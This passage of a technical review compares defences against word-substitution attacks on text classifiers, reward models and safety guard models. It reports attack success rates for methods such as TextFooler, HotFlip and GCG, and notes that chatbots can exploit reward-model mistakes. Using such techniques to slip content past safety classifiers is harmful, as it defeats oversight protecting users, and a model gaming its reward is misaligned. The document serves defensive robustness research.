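Filtering did little to reduce false alarms. The DistilBERT detector wrongly flagged 56% of harmless comments that attacks had altered to look toxic. After training on the filtered examples, it flagged 75%, presumably because every altered comment in training was toxic and the detector learned to treat odd wording as a sign of toxicity. Adding altered harmless comments in balanced numbers reduced false alarms to 53% and raised F1 to 82.0%. SP-Defense alters texts of every label, which should avoid this problem.

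### Why does SP-Defense lose so little accuracy?

SP-Defense has no filter for meaning, so it ought to produce many labelling errors, yet clean accuracy barely falls. There are at least three possible explanations, and more than one could be true:

- **One word per sentence.** A single swap may change the true label less often than several would.
- **Redundant evidence.** Many texts contain other words that settle the label, particularly news stories.
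- **A clean starting model.** The classifier has already trained on original text, so it may know the meaning of "bad" too well for later errors to undo.

The cheapest first step would be to have people label a few hundred of the altered sentences. If nearly all of them kept their label, there would be no puzzle. Otherwise, three comparisons could separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Comparison | Expected result if it is right |
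|---|---|---|
| One word per sentence | Replace one, two, four or eight words | Clean accuracy falls as the number rises |
| Redundant evidence | Split test texts by whether masking one word changes the prediction | Losses concentrate in texts that depend on one word |
| Clean starting model | Skip the first stage and use the mixed batches throughout | Clean accuracy falls much further |

Replacing more words also removes evidence, so the first comparison would need human labels for each setting to show whether mislabelling had risen too.

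### Ignoring words that matter

A defence can also make a classifier too stable. If the classifier learns from mislabelled examples that "never" doesn't matter, it will resist attacks that insert the word but will also misread "the jokes are never funny". Researchers use the term excessive invariance for cases where the prediction stays the same even though the true label has changed.

The problem first drew attention in image classification. Jacobsen (2019) found in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained to withstand small changes to an image were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that altered its true label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes the same conflict between resisting these two kinds of change, and argues that data augmentation may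 help with both.

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) replaced one word in a text with its antonym to test whether a model would wrongly keep its prediction. In one example, BERT classified two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates. After "difference" became "sameness" in one of them, BERT still classified them as duplicates, with higher confidence. In the table below, an antonym attack succeeds if the prediction stays the same, and a synonym attack succeeds if it changes. SAFER here means training on random synonym substitutions.

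| Training of BERT on MNLI | Clean accuracy | Antonym attack success | Synonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| A2T | 84.4% | 56.5% | 21.7% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 63.3% | 10.6% |
| Balanced adversarial training | 84.7% | 34.3% | 25.7% |

SAFER makes BERT much more robust to synonyms but less sensitive to antonyms, and clean accuracy barely reflects the change. With RoBERTa, the antonym attack's success rate rises from 55.9% to 67.2%. Some antonym swaps don't change the true label, so the differences between the rates are more reliable than the rates themselves. SAFER also made the classifier less responsive to added or removed negations on a dataset of duplicate questions, but not significantly so on MNLI.

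The last row shows Chen and colleagues' remedy, which trains the classifier to represent a text as closer to its synonym version than to its antonym version. This greatly reduces the antonym errors without lowering clean accuracy, but it keeps less than half of SAFER's gain against synonym substitutions.

SP-Defense could have the same weakness on film reviews, and the measures that Xu and colleagues report would not detect it. A classifier that ignored "never" would have a higher ρ and a lower attack success rate, while its clean accuracy might hardly change. A suitable test would insert a negation that reverses the verdict into favourable reviews, confirm the new label with human readers and count how often the defended classifier still labels the reviews positive.

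## How does augmentation compare with other defences?

In the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues, augmentation with adversarial examples roughly doubled BERT's accuracy under TextFooler attacks. The best defence in the benchmark, which trained on shifted embeddings instead of altered text, did better. Later studies disagree about how much better it is, and several common testing practices can make a defence look stronger than it is.

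### One set of rules for every attacker

Li and colleagues tested eleven defences, all on BERT, and held every attack to the same four limits:

- The altered text must score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original.
- Each word has at most 50 possible substitutes.
- The attacker may change at most 30% of the words in an AG News story, or 10% in an IMDB review.
- The attacker may make at most 50 queries per word of text, or 2,200 for a 44-word news story.

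The percentages differ, but 10% of an average IMDB review still allows about 21 changes, compared with 13 for an average news story. Li and colleagues left out genetic and swarm attacks because these were slow and did poorly under the query limit.

Defenders could not use the attackers' synonym list and had to build their own from a different embedding space. Even so, about 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attackers' list, and for those words the attackers' list included 73% of the defenders' synonyms.

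| Defence | Method | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 94.5% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial data augmentation | Altered text | 94.4% | 38.6% | 91.9% | 19.0% |
| MixADA | Altered text, blended | 94.3% | 37.5% | 91.9% | 19.0% |
| PGD-K | Shifted embeddings | 94.7% | 24.8% | 93.2% | 26.0% |
| FreeLB | Shifted embeddings | 94.7% | 31.6% | 93.0% | 29.4% |
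| TA-VAT | Shifted embeddings | 94.8% | 31.0% | 93.0% | 28.2% |
| InfoBERT | Shifted embeddings | 95.1% | 31.8% | 92.0% | 19.2% |
| FreeLB++ | Shifted embeddings | 95.1% | 51.5% | 93.2% | 45.3% |
| DNE | Synonym regions | 93.9% | 28.7% | 90.4% | 28.0% |
| ASCC | Synonym regions | 92.3% | 28.2% | 87.8% | 19.4% |
| SAFER | Random synonyms | 94.3% | 31.8% | 91.5% | 39.5% |
| RanMASK | Random masks | 91.7% | 37.9% | 92.3% | 22.0% |

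DNE and ASCC train on points in the region between the embeddings of a word and its synonyms. SAFER and RanMASK classify many randomly altered copies of each text, and here they average the scores.

On AG News, augmentation ranks second to FreeLB++ and barely reduces clean accuracy. On IMDB, it ties with MixADA for the lowest accuracy of any defence. Li and colleagues describe augmentation as generating its examples before training, which would fit Ivgi and Berant's finding that a fixed set of TextFooler examples helped much less on IMDB than fresh ones.

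The other two attacks were BERT-Attack and TextBugger, which mixes misspellings with word swaps. Accuracy under attack came out as follows:

| Defence | AG News, TextBugger | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextBugger | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 27.2% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 43.3% | 42.9% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| MixADA | 36.4% | 39.1% | 11.5% | 7.6% |
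| FreeLB | 32.9% | 43.9% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| SAFER | 41.2% | 39.3% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 45.0% | 49.5% | 18.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 55.9% | 41.8% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

Augmentation slightly beats FreeLB++ under BERT-Attack on AG News, but on IMDB augmentation barely helps against that attack. MixADA never beats plain augmentation by more than 0.2 points.

Li and colleagues point out that augmentation requires knowing the attack in advance to generate its examples, while FreeLB++ uses no information about the attack. This gave augmentation another advantage, which the rules were supposed to remove.

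### Training on shifted embeddings

Embedding-space training skips the search for words. If $e(x)$ is the sequence of embeddings for a text $x$, the defender looks for the shift $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and trains the classifier to be right anyway:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \leq \epsilon} L(\theta,\, e(x) + \delta,\, y) \right].$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the shift small. To approximate the maximum, the defender starts from a small random shift, computes the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to $\delta$, and takes a step of length $\alpha$ in that direction:

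$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \alpha \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}.$$

If the new shift is longer than $\epsilon$, the defender shrinks it to length $\epsilon$. After a few steps, the defender trains the classifier on the shifted embeddings with the original label.

The method needs no synonym list and never puts "bad" into a favourable review. Its weakness, which MixADA shares, is that it trains the classifier on inputs no attacker could submit.

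FreeLB++ is FreeLB without the limit $\epsilon$ and with more steps (30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB). The shift still can't grow forever. Each step has length $\alpha$, so $t$ steps can move the embeddings by at most about $t\alpha$. Li and colleagues varied the limit on AG News and measured accuracy under TextFooler:

| Limit on the shift | PGD-K | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8% | 30.5% |
| 0.1 | 43.6% | 36.1% |
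| 1 | 45.2% | 45.8% |
| None | 45.2% | 45.8% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 94.9% and 95.5% throughout. Earlier work, which used these methods mainly to improve clean accuracy, typically limited embedding shifts to 0.01. Substituting a word probably moves the embedding much farther than that, so training within this limit doesn't include shifts as large as those from real substitutions.

The table also shows that PGD-K's accuracy more than doubles with the same change, so the gain seems to come from large shifts in general rather than from FreeLB++ in particular. FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' own method, and they ran the rival defences with the settings from the original papers. With 30 steps, FreeLB++ also takes roughly 30 times as much computation as ordinary training.

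Yang, Liu and He (2025), in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, reduce the number of steps to one. They noticed that the shift from one step agrees in sign with the shift from several steps on more than 90% of dimensions, and that the shift for a given text changes little from one epoch to the next. Their method therefore starts in the direction it found for the same text in the previous epoch.

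On IMDB, this raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 24.5% to 70.8%, with clean accuracy unchanged at 95.0%. On AG News, accuracy under the same attack rose from 20.5% to 62.3%. Longer training explains much of the gain, since accuracy under attack on IMDB was only 37.8% after 10 epochs and reached 70.8% after 30. Multi-step training reached a similar level after 30 epochs but took three times as long.

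The protection depends heavily on the attack. Under MAYA, which rephrases whole sentences as well as replacing words, accuracy was 8.8%, compared with 4.3% for ordinary training. Yang and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a classifier trained on altered text, so their results can't show how much better embedding-space training now performs than augmentation.

Other researchers have also got worse results with FreeLB++. *GenFighter* (Islam, Serra and Jajodia, 2024) reports 22.1% accuracy for it under TextFooler on IMDB, less than half the 45.3% originally reported. When they applied it to RoBERTa on AG News, clean accuracy fell to 33.4%, possibly because the large shifts stopped the classifier from learning the task.

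### A comparison that favours augmentation

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Li and colleagues. They compared three ways of training BERT:

- adding new texts that don't target the classifier, made with SSMBA or back-translation;
- training on the outputs of attacks (A2T, A2T-MLM or BERT-Attack);
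- training on shifted embeddings, either with the true label (PGD-AT) or by penalising any change in the prediction (LDS).

The success rates below are averages over TextFooler, A2T, BAE and PSO.

| Training | IMDB, attack success | MR, attack success | IMDB, clean accuracy | MR, clean accuracy | IMDB, training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8% | 62.0% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 79 min |
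| SSMBA | 61.0% | 60.3% | 93.5% | 85.2% | 113 min |
| Back-translation | 41.6% | 56.5% | 93.4% | 85.0% | 211 min |
| A2T | 59.5% | 56.1% | 92.6% | 83.6% | 1,601 min |
| A2T-MLM | 49.2% | 57.2% | 92.7% | 83.9% | 1,494 min |
| BERT-Attack | 52.6% | 56.1% | 92.6% | 84.6% | 1,495 min |
| LDS | 71.4% | 61.5% | 93.2% | 86.5% | 163 min |
| PGD-AT | 66.2% | 60.5% | 93.8% | 86.6% | 158 min |

Altinisik and colleagues conclude that training on attacks gives the best robustness and training on shifted embeddings gives the best clean accuracy. PGD-AT fits the claim about clean accuracy, with the highest score on both datasets. But their figures don't support the robustness claim very well, because back-translation has by far the lowest attack success rate on IMDB and comes within half a point of the best on MR. Back-translation also takes about an eighth as long to train as A2T.

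That result casts doubt on whether a defender needs adversarial examples at all. But Yoo and Qi got a much smaller benefit from back-translation on IMDB, so it would be unwise to rely on one result.

Shifted embeddings probably performed poorly for the simpler reason that the shifts were too small. Altinisik and colleagues capped them at 0.003 and took three steps, and Li and colleagues had already found that very small shifts add little robustness. But the cap can't fully explain the results, because PGD-AT raised TextFooler's success rate on IMDB from 80.6% to 94.7%, and such small shifts should have little effect in either direction.

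### What can make a defence look stronger

When Li and colleagues let defenders use the attacker's synonym list on AG News, accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER, from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. Many papers had tested these defences assuming that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms.

SAFER's accuracy rises from 31.8% to 78.6% when its random copies vote instead of averaging their scores. This is probably because voting hides the scores that would guide the attacker, as in the tests by Zeng and colleagues.

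Adversarial texts saved from earlier attacks are a weak test of any defence. Xu, Berti-Equille and colleagues (2022) found in *In Situ Augmentation for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* that adversarial training improved accuracy by an average of 53.7 points on texts that had fooled the original BERT classifier, but by only 6.6 points when they attacked the retrained classifier. Their own defence, which rewrites each text before classifying it, improved accuracy by 51.5 and 17.3 points respectively. Its larger gain under fresh attack may come partly from its majority vote over ten rewrites, which hides the classifier's scores from the attacker.

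**Extreme confidence.** A classifier can also hide its scores without voting. To turn its raw scores $l_c$ into probabilities, a classifier uses

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(l_c / T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i / T)},$$

where the temperature $T$ is normally 1. Suppose there are two labels and the correct one leads by 2. Its probability is 0.88. If a substitution cuts the lead to 1, the probability falls to 0.73, and the attacker knows to keep that word. With $T = 0.01$, the leads become 200 and 100. Both probabilities round to exactly 1, so the attacker sees no change, even though every predicted label is the same as before.

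Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tried this on MR with DeBERTa, another relative of BERT. They then let the attacker undo it by picking the temperature that best fits the classifier's confidence to its real accuracy on some labelled texts. The attacker searches for substitutions using this rescaled copy and submits the altered texts to the original classifier.

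| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextFooler, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 17.8% | – |
| The same, with confidence raised | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Shifted embeddings, normalised gradients | 88.6% | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| Augmentation with misspelt adversarial texts | 87.1% | 22.4% | 22.4% |

The first fake gain was deliberate, but the other was a side effect of the training code, which rescales each gradient to a standard length and so makes the classifier extremely confident. A team could easily publish that 58.0% believing the gain was real.

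Augmentation's gain is small but remains after the check. Raina and colleagues also found that training with a temperature of 200, which takes little extra compute, produces a similar real gain. Training this way gave 26.8% under TextFooler on its own and 26.9% when combined with augmentation.

Long training could also cause overconfidence, so the 30-epoch results of Yang and colleagues would be more convincing after rescaling. The same is true of the results for SP-Defense, which trains for twice as many batches as its undefended baseline.

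### What a guarantee adds

Since a failed attack doesn't prove that a text is safe, accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on true robustness. A certified defence gives a lower limit. For a text $x$ with a set $S(x)$ of permitted versions, a certificate is a proof that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x).$$

No augmentation scheme by itself proves that a classifier's prediction will stay the same under word substitutions. SAFER does provide such a proof, but only for versions of a text made with permitted substitutions. It certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews against its own synonym table but scored 39.5% in the benchmark, where the attackers used other synonyms and SAFER averaged scores instead of voting. The proof therefore covered neither the attack nor the classifier tested.

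*Growth-bound training.* Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit how steeply a network's outputs can change. They compute a matrix $M$ whose entry $M_{ij}$ is at least as large as the slope of output $i$ with respect to input number $j$, whatever the text. If a substitution shifts the inputs by $\delta$, output $i$ can't change by more than

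$$\sum_j M_{ij} |\delta_j|.$$

Suppose each of two label scores changes by at most 0.5 per unit change in the first input and 0.2 per unit change in the second. A substitution that shifts the inputs by 0.4 and 1.0 can then move each score by at most 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.4. If the correct label leads by 1.0, it still leads by at least 0.2 after the substitution, so the prediction doesn't change. Training adds the sum of the entries of $M$ to the loss, which pushes the bounds down.

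Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a bound on curvature, meaning how fast the slopes themselves change. With $T_{ijk}$ as the limit on the second derivatives, the possible change becomes

$$\sum_j M_{ij} |\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j,k} T_{ijk} |\delta_j| |\delta_k|.$$

Both papers test convolutional networks (CNNs) and bidirectional recurrent networks (BiLSTMs) on IMDB and on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions in ten topics. ATFL, the baseline closest to augmentation, trains on fresh examples from the gradient attack of Wang and colleagues. Growth-bound training beats ATFL in every test, and its lead is 12.7 points for the CNN on IMDB under the PWWS attack.

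S-GBT appears to go much further, with a gain over growth-bound training of up to 23.4 points. But Bouri and colleagues attack only texts that the classifier already labels correctly, and report the share that survive. That is why accuracy on Yahoo! Answers can be 90.7% under attack and 63.3% without one. The figures for the older defences are identical to those in the 2025 paper, which seem to count all the sampled texts. Multiplying S-GBT's figures by its clean accuracy puts them on roughly the same footing. These are the results under PSO:

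| Classifier and dataset | ATFL | Growth-bound | S-GBT, as reported | S-GBT, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDB | 64.7% | 84.3% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 74.0% | 84.3% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| CNN, Yahoo! Answers | 62.5% | 67.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| BiLSTM, Yahoo! Answers | 60.3% | 68.6% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

After conversion, S-GBT does worse than growth-bound training in all four rows, and worse than ATFL on Yahoo! Answers. It also lowers clean accuracy by about 8 to 10 points in three of those rows.

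Both papers call some of these figures "certified robust accuracy", but their tables list the same numbers as accuracy under the PSO attack. They are therefore upper limits on robust accuracy, like any other attack result. The published bounds cover only one recurrent cell, or the convolution and pooling layers, so a proof for a whole text would also have to cover the rest of the classifier.

For BERT on IMDB, Bouri and Saoud report 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler, against 45.3% for FreeLB++ and 19.0% for MixADA. They don't include plain augmentation. The size of the lead is uncertain because most of the comparison figures match those in Li and colleagues' benchmark, which restricted the attacker in ways that Bouri and Saoud's test did not. SAFER is an exception, with 9.5% in Bouri and Saoud's paper and 39.5% in the benchmark.

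### Detecting altered text

A defender can also leave the classifier alone and try to spot altered texts. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, use the gradient for this. Their detector works in four steps:

1. Rank the words by the size of the classifier's gradient at each one.
2. Mask the top 20 words, one at a time.
3. Measure how far each mask moves the classifier's internal representation of the text.
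4. Give the pattern of movements to a small recurrent network, which decides whether someone has altered the text.

Masking a word moved the representation about 1.9 times as far in altered texts as in ordinary ones. With RoBERTa on AG News, the detector's accuracy was 88.7% on TextFooler attacks and 84.5% on BERT-Attack. Its lowest accuracy was 75.5%, for BERT-Attack against DeBERTa on IMDB.

Detectors can also perform poorly on attacks they weren't trained on. When a detector trained on TextFooler was tested on BERT-Attack, its F1 score fell only from 0.90 to 0.84, but the drop was from 0.94 to 0.65 when the training attack was DeepWordBug, which misspells words.

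Tuck and Verma compare GPS only with two other detectors and include no augmentation baseline. Detection accuracy also isn't comparable with accuracy under attack, partly because half of the test texts were altered. If only one text in 100 were altered and the detector were right 89% of the time on both altered and ordinary texts, then out of 10,000 texts it would catch 89 of the 100 altered ones and wrongly flag 1,089 ordinary ones. About 92% of its alarms would be false. Augmentation raises no alarms and adds no computation at prediction time, while GPS needs an extra pass through the classifier for every masked word.

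The altered texts in this test had fooled the classifier, but they were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who can query both could reject any substitution the detector flags and keep searching, so the reported accuracy may not hold against someone who knows about the detector.

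## Do the gains carry over to larger models and safety classifiers?

Mistakes by a classifier that screens a chatbot's replies can do more harm than a mislabelled film review. Chandler gives the example of a bank, which could be liable for any reply that reads as financial advice.

Most of the evidence on augmentation comes from BERT and its close relatives, which have roughly 110 million parameters. Developers increasingly screen chatbots with guard models, language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Many guard models have billions of parameters.

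In the SP-Defense paper, Xu and colleagues trained BERT, distilBERT and RoBERTa classifiers, and created altered sentences using gradients, random draws and word counts. They did not test large language models, though the paper's journal title might suggest it by including the phrase "Using LLMs to Create Synthetic Training Examples". None of their four datasets contains chatbot replies. The hate-speech dataset is the closest to what a safety filter would handle.

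### Does a larger classifier need the defence?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models resist word changes without special training. They used Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 classifiers with 0.5 to 14 billion, on tasks that included spam detection and IMDB review classification.

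Their attacks append tokens (words or word pieces) to a text rather than replacing its words. The simplest, RandomToken, adds ten random tokens and redraws them until the label flips or the budget runs out. GCG also adds ten tokens, but improves them step by step, using the gradient to shortlist changes and the classifier to test them. BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens from a small language model's suggestions.

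Appending tokens leaves the original text intact, so the true label rarely changes. But the attacker also can't remove the one word a label depends on, and removing that word seems to cause many one-word flips. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about word substitution.

Without adversarial training, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. GCG succeeded on nearly all IMDB reviews against the smallest Pythia model, but on fewer than 20% against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Results for the random attack were similarly uneven.

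The little evidence on attacks that replace words is mixed. Howe and colleagues cite work by Yang and others (2024) that found some improvement in robustness with model size. But *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, by Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, found no steady trend in a family of reward models, which score a chatbot's responses. An attack that replaced words with a language model's suggestions succeeded 95.0% of the time against the 1-billion-parameter model, 89.7% against the 3-billion and 93.7% against the 8-billion.

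### Adversarial training as models grow

Howe and colleagues then trained their classifiers in rounds. In each round, they attacked 200 new texts using the current classifier, added the results to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds, with 1,000 attacked texts, cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds cut the rate to below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved.

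Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation in total because each round requires more. A large classifier is therefore a good choice for a defender who has few adversarial examples but enough computing power.

Training on RandomToken cut GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but it helped larger models less. Howe and colleagues suspect that learning simple lessons is enough to bring a success rate down from nearly 100%, but not to improve a model that already resists half the attacks. If the same holds for word substitution, random augmentation will be less useful for a large guard model than it was for BERT. Training on GCG protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack.

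Protection also depended on where the attacker put the added tokens. Large models trained on texts with the tokens at the end kept most of their protection when the tokens were inserted 90% of the way through. No model was reliably protected when the tokens came at the start. SP-Defense should have less of this problem because it changes words throughout the text.

For a given model size, attackers still had the advantage. If both sides doubled their computation, the attack success rate went up. This advantage shrank as models grew. Extrapolating beyond the models they tested, Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend.

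### Rerankers and reward models

Tamber and colleagues provide a closer test of augmentation, because three of their attacks edit the existing text. They trained three kinds of model that give texts a score instead of a label:

- A retriever, built on BERT, finds passages that match a search query.
- A reranker, with 0.6 billion parameters, puts those passages in a better order.
- A reward model, with 3 billion parameters, scores chatbot responses.

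An editing attack on the retriever or reranker succeeds if an irrelevant passage ranks first after the edits. An attack on the reward model succeeds if the edits make a rejected response score higher than the preferred one.

The edits are simple changes (inserting, deleting or swapping characters and words), gradient-guided HotFlip swaps, or swaps suggested by a language model. Another attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeds if the score goes up at all.

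For training on simple edits, HotFlip swaps and injected sentences, Tamber and colleagues make an altered copy $x'$ of each text $x$ and add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$w \, \max(0,\; s(x') - s(x))^2.$$

Here $s$ is the model's score and $w$ sets the strength of the training. The penalty is $0.25w$ if an edit raises the score from 2.0 to 2.5, and zero if the edit lowers it. This assumes only that the edit hasn't improved the text, which is safer than assuming that the text's label is still correct.

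They also tried training on shifted embeddings and on paraphrases, where the penalty applies to any difference in score. The combined scheme uses everything except paraphrases. The table shows results for the reward model at medium training strength. The middle four columns are attack success rates, and the last is average accuracy at picking the preferred response.

| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Language-model swaps | Injected sentence | Ordinary accuracy |
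|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| Shifted embeddings | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% | 63.3% |
| Injected sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% | 62.7% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

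The reranker results follow, with a standard score for ranking quality in the last column:

| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Language-model swaps | Injected sentence | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% | 61.5 |
| Simple edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 23.0% | 62.1 |
| HotFlip swaps | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 21.8% | 61.5 |
| Shifted embeddings | 91.1% | 97.6% | 94.9% | 20.1% | 62.2 |
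| Injected sentences | 96.2% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.20% | 61.9 |
| Paraphrases | 95.9% | 98.3% | 94.5% | 21.1% | 62.3 |
| Combined | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.32% | 62.4 |

Gradient-guided training works on a model almost 30 times the size of BERT. It lowers the success rate of HotFlip against the reward model by 27 points and the success rate of simple edits by 20. Training on simple edits also transfers to HotFlip, but less strongly. Training on shifted embeddings gives only a little protection, perhaps because it took one small step per text. Training on paraphrases barely protects the reward model and makes the reranker slightly more vulnerable to edits.

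At medium strength, training on HotFlip or simple edits did not make the reranker more resistant to injected sentences, and training on simple edits at the weakest setting raised the injection success rate to 28.9%. Training on injected sentences gave the reward model some protection against edits but the reranker none, so a defender who expects both kinds of attack has to train on both.

Combining methods protects against a range of attacks, but can weaken protection against a particular one. HotFlip succeeds against the reranker 94.5% of the time after combined training, compared with 88.3% after HotFlip training alone. The combined scheme picks one kind of change at random for each text, so the model trains on fewer HotFlip swaps. SP-Defense also divides its batches between several kinds of change and could have the same trade-off.

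Language-model swaps are the closest of these attacks to BAE and BERT-Attack, and at medium strength no training method brings their success rate below 90%. However, combined training raises the average number of edits needed to fool the reward model from 49 to 83, counting each failed attack as 512 edits. The strongest HotFlip training raises the average to 140 edits and lowers the success rate to 89.7%.

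These attacks are far less restricted than TextFooler or CLARE. They can make up to 512 edits, test about 131,000 variants of a text, and change its meaning freely. In one example, 113 swaps turned a passage about trees into a garbled one about coffee, which then ranked first for a question about caffeine. The new passage is a poor answer but no longer completely off topic, so some of the successful attacks may reflect a real change in relevance.

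A weaker search can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a defence look more effective than it is. When Tamber and colleagues attacked the retriever with simple edits and one-sixteenth of the full budget, strong training on such edits seemed to cut the attack's success rate from 72.2% to 9.3%. With the full budget, the rate fell only from 99.7% to 78.0%.

Ordinary performance barely changes, and the combined scheme slightly improves the retriever and reranker. This is partly because the medium strength was meant to be the one with the lowest ordinary loss on held-out data. But even the strongest HotFlip training lowers the reward model's accuracy by only half a point.

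Tamber and colleagues also tested whether the added robustness is useful in practice. Developers often train a chatbot to produce responses that a reward model scores highly, and the chatbot can end up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The researchers trained chatbots with 8 billion parameters using either an ordinary reward model or one trained with the combined scheme. In one comparison, a language model judge preferred the chatbot trained with the combined-scheme reward model 46.1% of the time and the other chatbot 39.9%, with the rest tied. Because this test didn't use a fixed list of attacks, it is good evidence that the training generalises, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from word swaps.

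### Guard models

Two guard models have used reworded training text, but their results don't measure robustness to word substitution. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose training data included typing errors and word-level paraphrases. Its benchmarks compare the finished model with other guards, so they can't isolate the effect of the rewording.

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a safety classifier with 300 million parameters. A language model replaced as many words as possible with synonyms in some of the classifier's training examples. Augmentation alone had a limited effect on performance on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user messages. ToxicChat tests ordinary detection, so the augmentation could still have helped against an attacker.

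Better measurements exist for changes to spelling and formatting. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, trained a guard with 0.6 billion parameters on both safe and harmful texts that they had disguised in eight ways. They tested it on Russian requests before and after similar alterations:

| Requests | Safe requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.3% | 4.1% |
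| Altered | 13.9% | 12.3% |

Even after this training, alterations more than double both missed harmful requests and false alarms on safe ones. Over six rounds of added data and one change of training objective, Oblakov and colleagues repeatedly found that reducing one kind of error on altered requests increased the other. Altering texts of both labels, which had reduced false alarms in the toxic-comment experiments, did not remove this trade-off. The researchers kept the model the same size throughout, so a larger one might have done better.

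The comparison with other guards gives some idea of the effect of size. On altered requests, the F1 score rose from 0.81 to 0.89 between the smallest and largest models in the Qwen3Guard family (0.6 and 8 billion parameters). But for Llama Guard 3 it fell from 0.77 with 1 billion parameters to 0.72 with 8 billion. The larger version raised fewer false alarms but missed more harmful requests. The alterations were all fixed in advance, so the scores don't measure resistance to an attacker who searches for weak points.

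David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, compared augmentation directly with ordinary training. They studied a probe, a small classifier that reads a larger model's internal state, in this case to detect malicious prompts sent to a language model with 8 billion parameters. They set the probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts and measured how many malicious ones it caught, with and without about three small typing errors per message:

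| Method | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Training on typing errors | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Reading the model's state after a fixed added text | 99.3% | 98.7% |

Augmentation recovered about 70% of the loss without lowering detection on ordinary prompts. Another method did better without training on any errors. It adds a short, fixed text after the user's message and reads the model's state at the end of that text, where the effect of an earlier error has largely faded. A more complex probe reading from the original position was no more robust than the simple one. For classifiers built on large models, the choice of which model state to read can matter more than augmentation.

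No one seems to have directly tested SP-Defense, A2T or a similar word-substitution scheme on a guard model yet. A test would involve training the same guard with and without the altered sentences, for the same number of batches, and then running new word-substitution attacks on both versions. The attacks should target both safe and harmful texts, because a guard can fail by blocking too much or too little, and people should check that the altered texts keep their labels.

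The training time would be manageable for a larger safety classifier. SP-Defense took 1.4 hours to train BERT on the hate-speech dataset, and a classifier with 8 billion parameters is about 73 times as large as BERT. If training time grows in proportion to size, one run would take about 100 hours on a comparable GPU.
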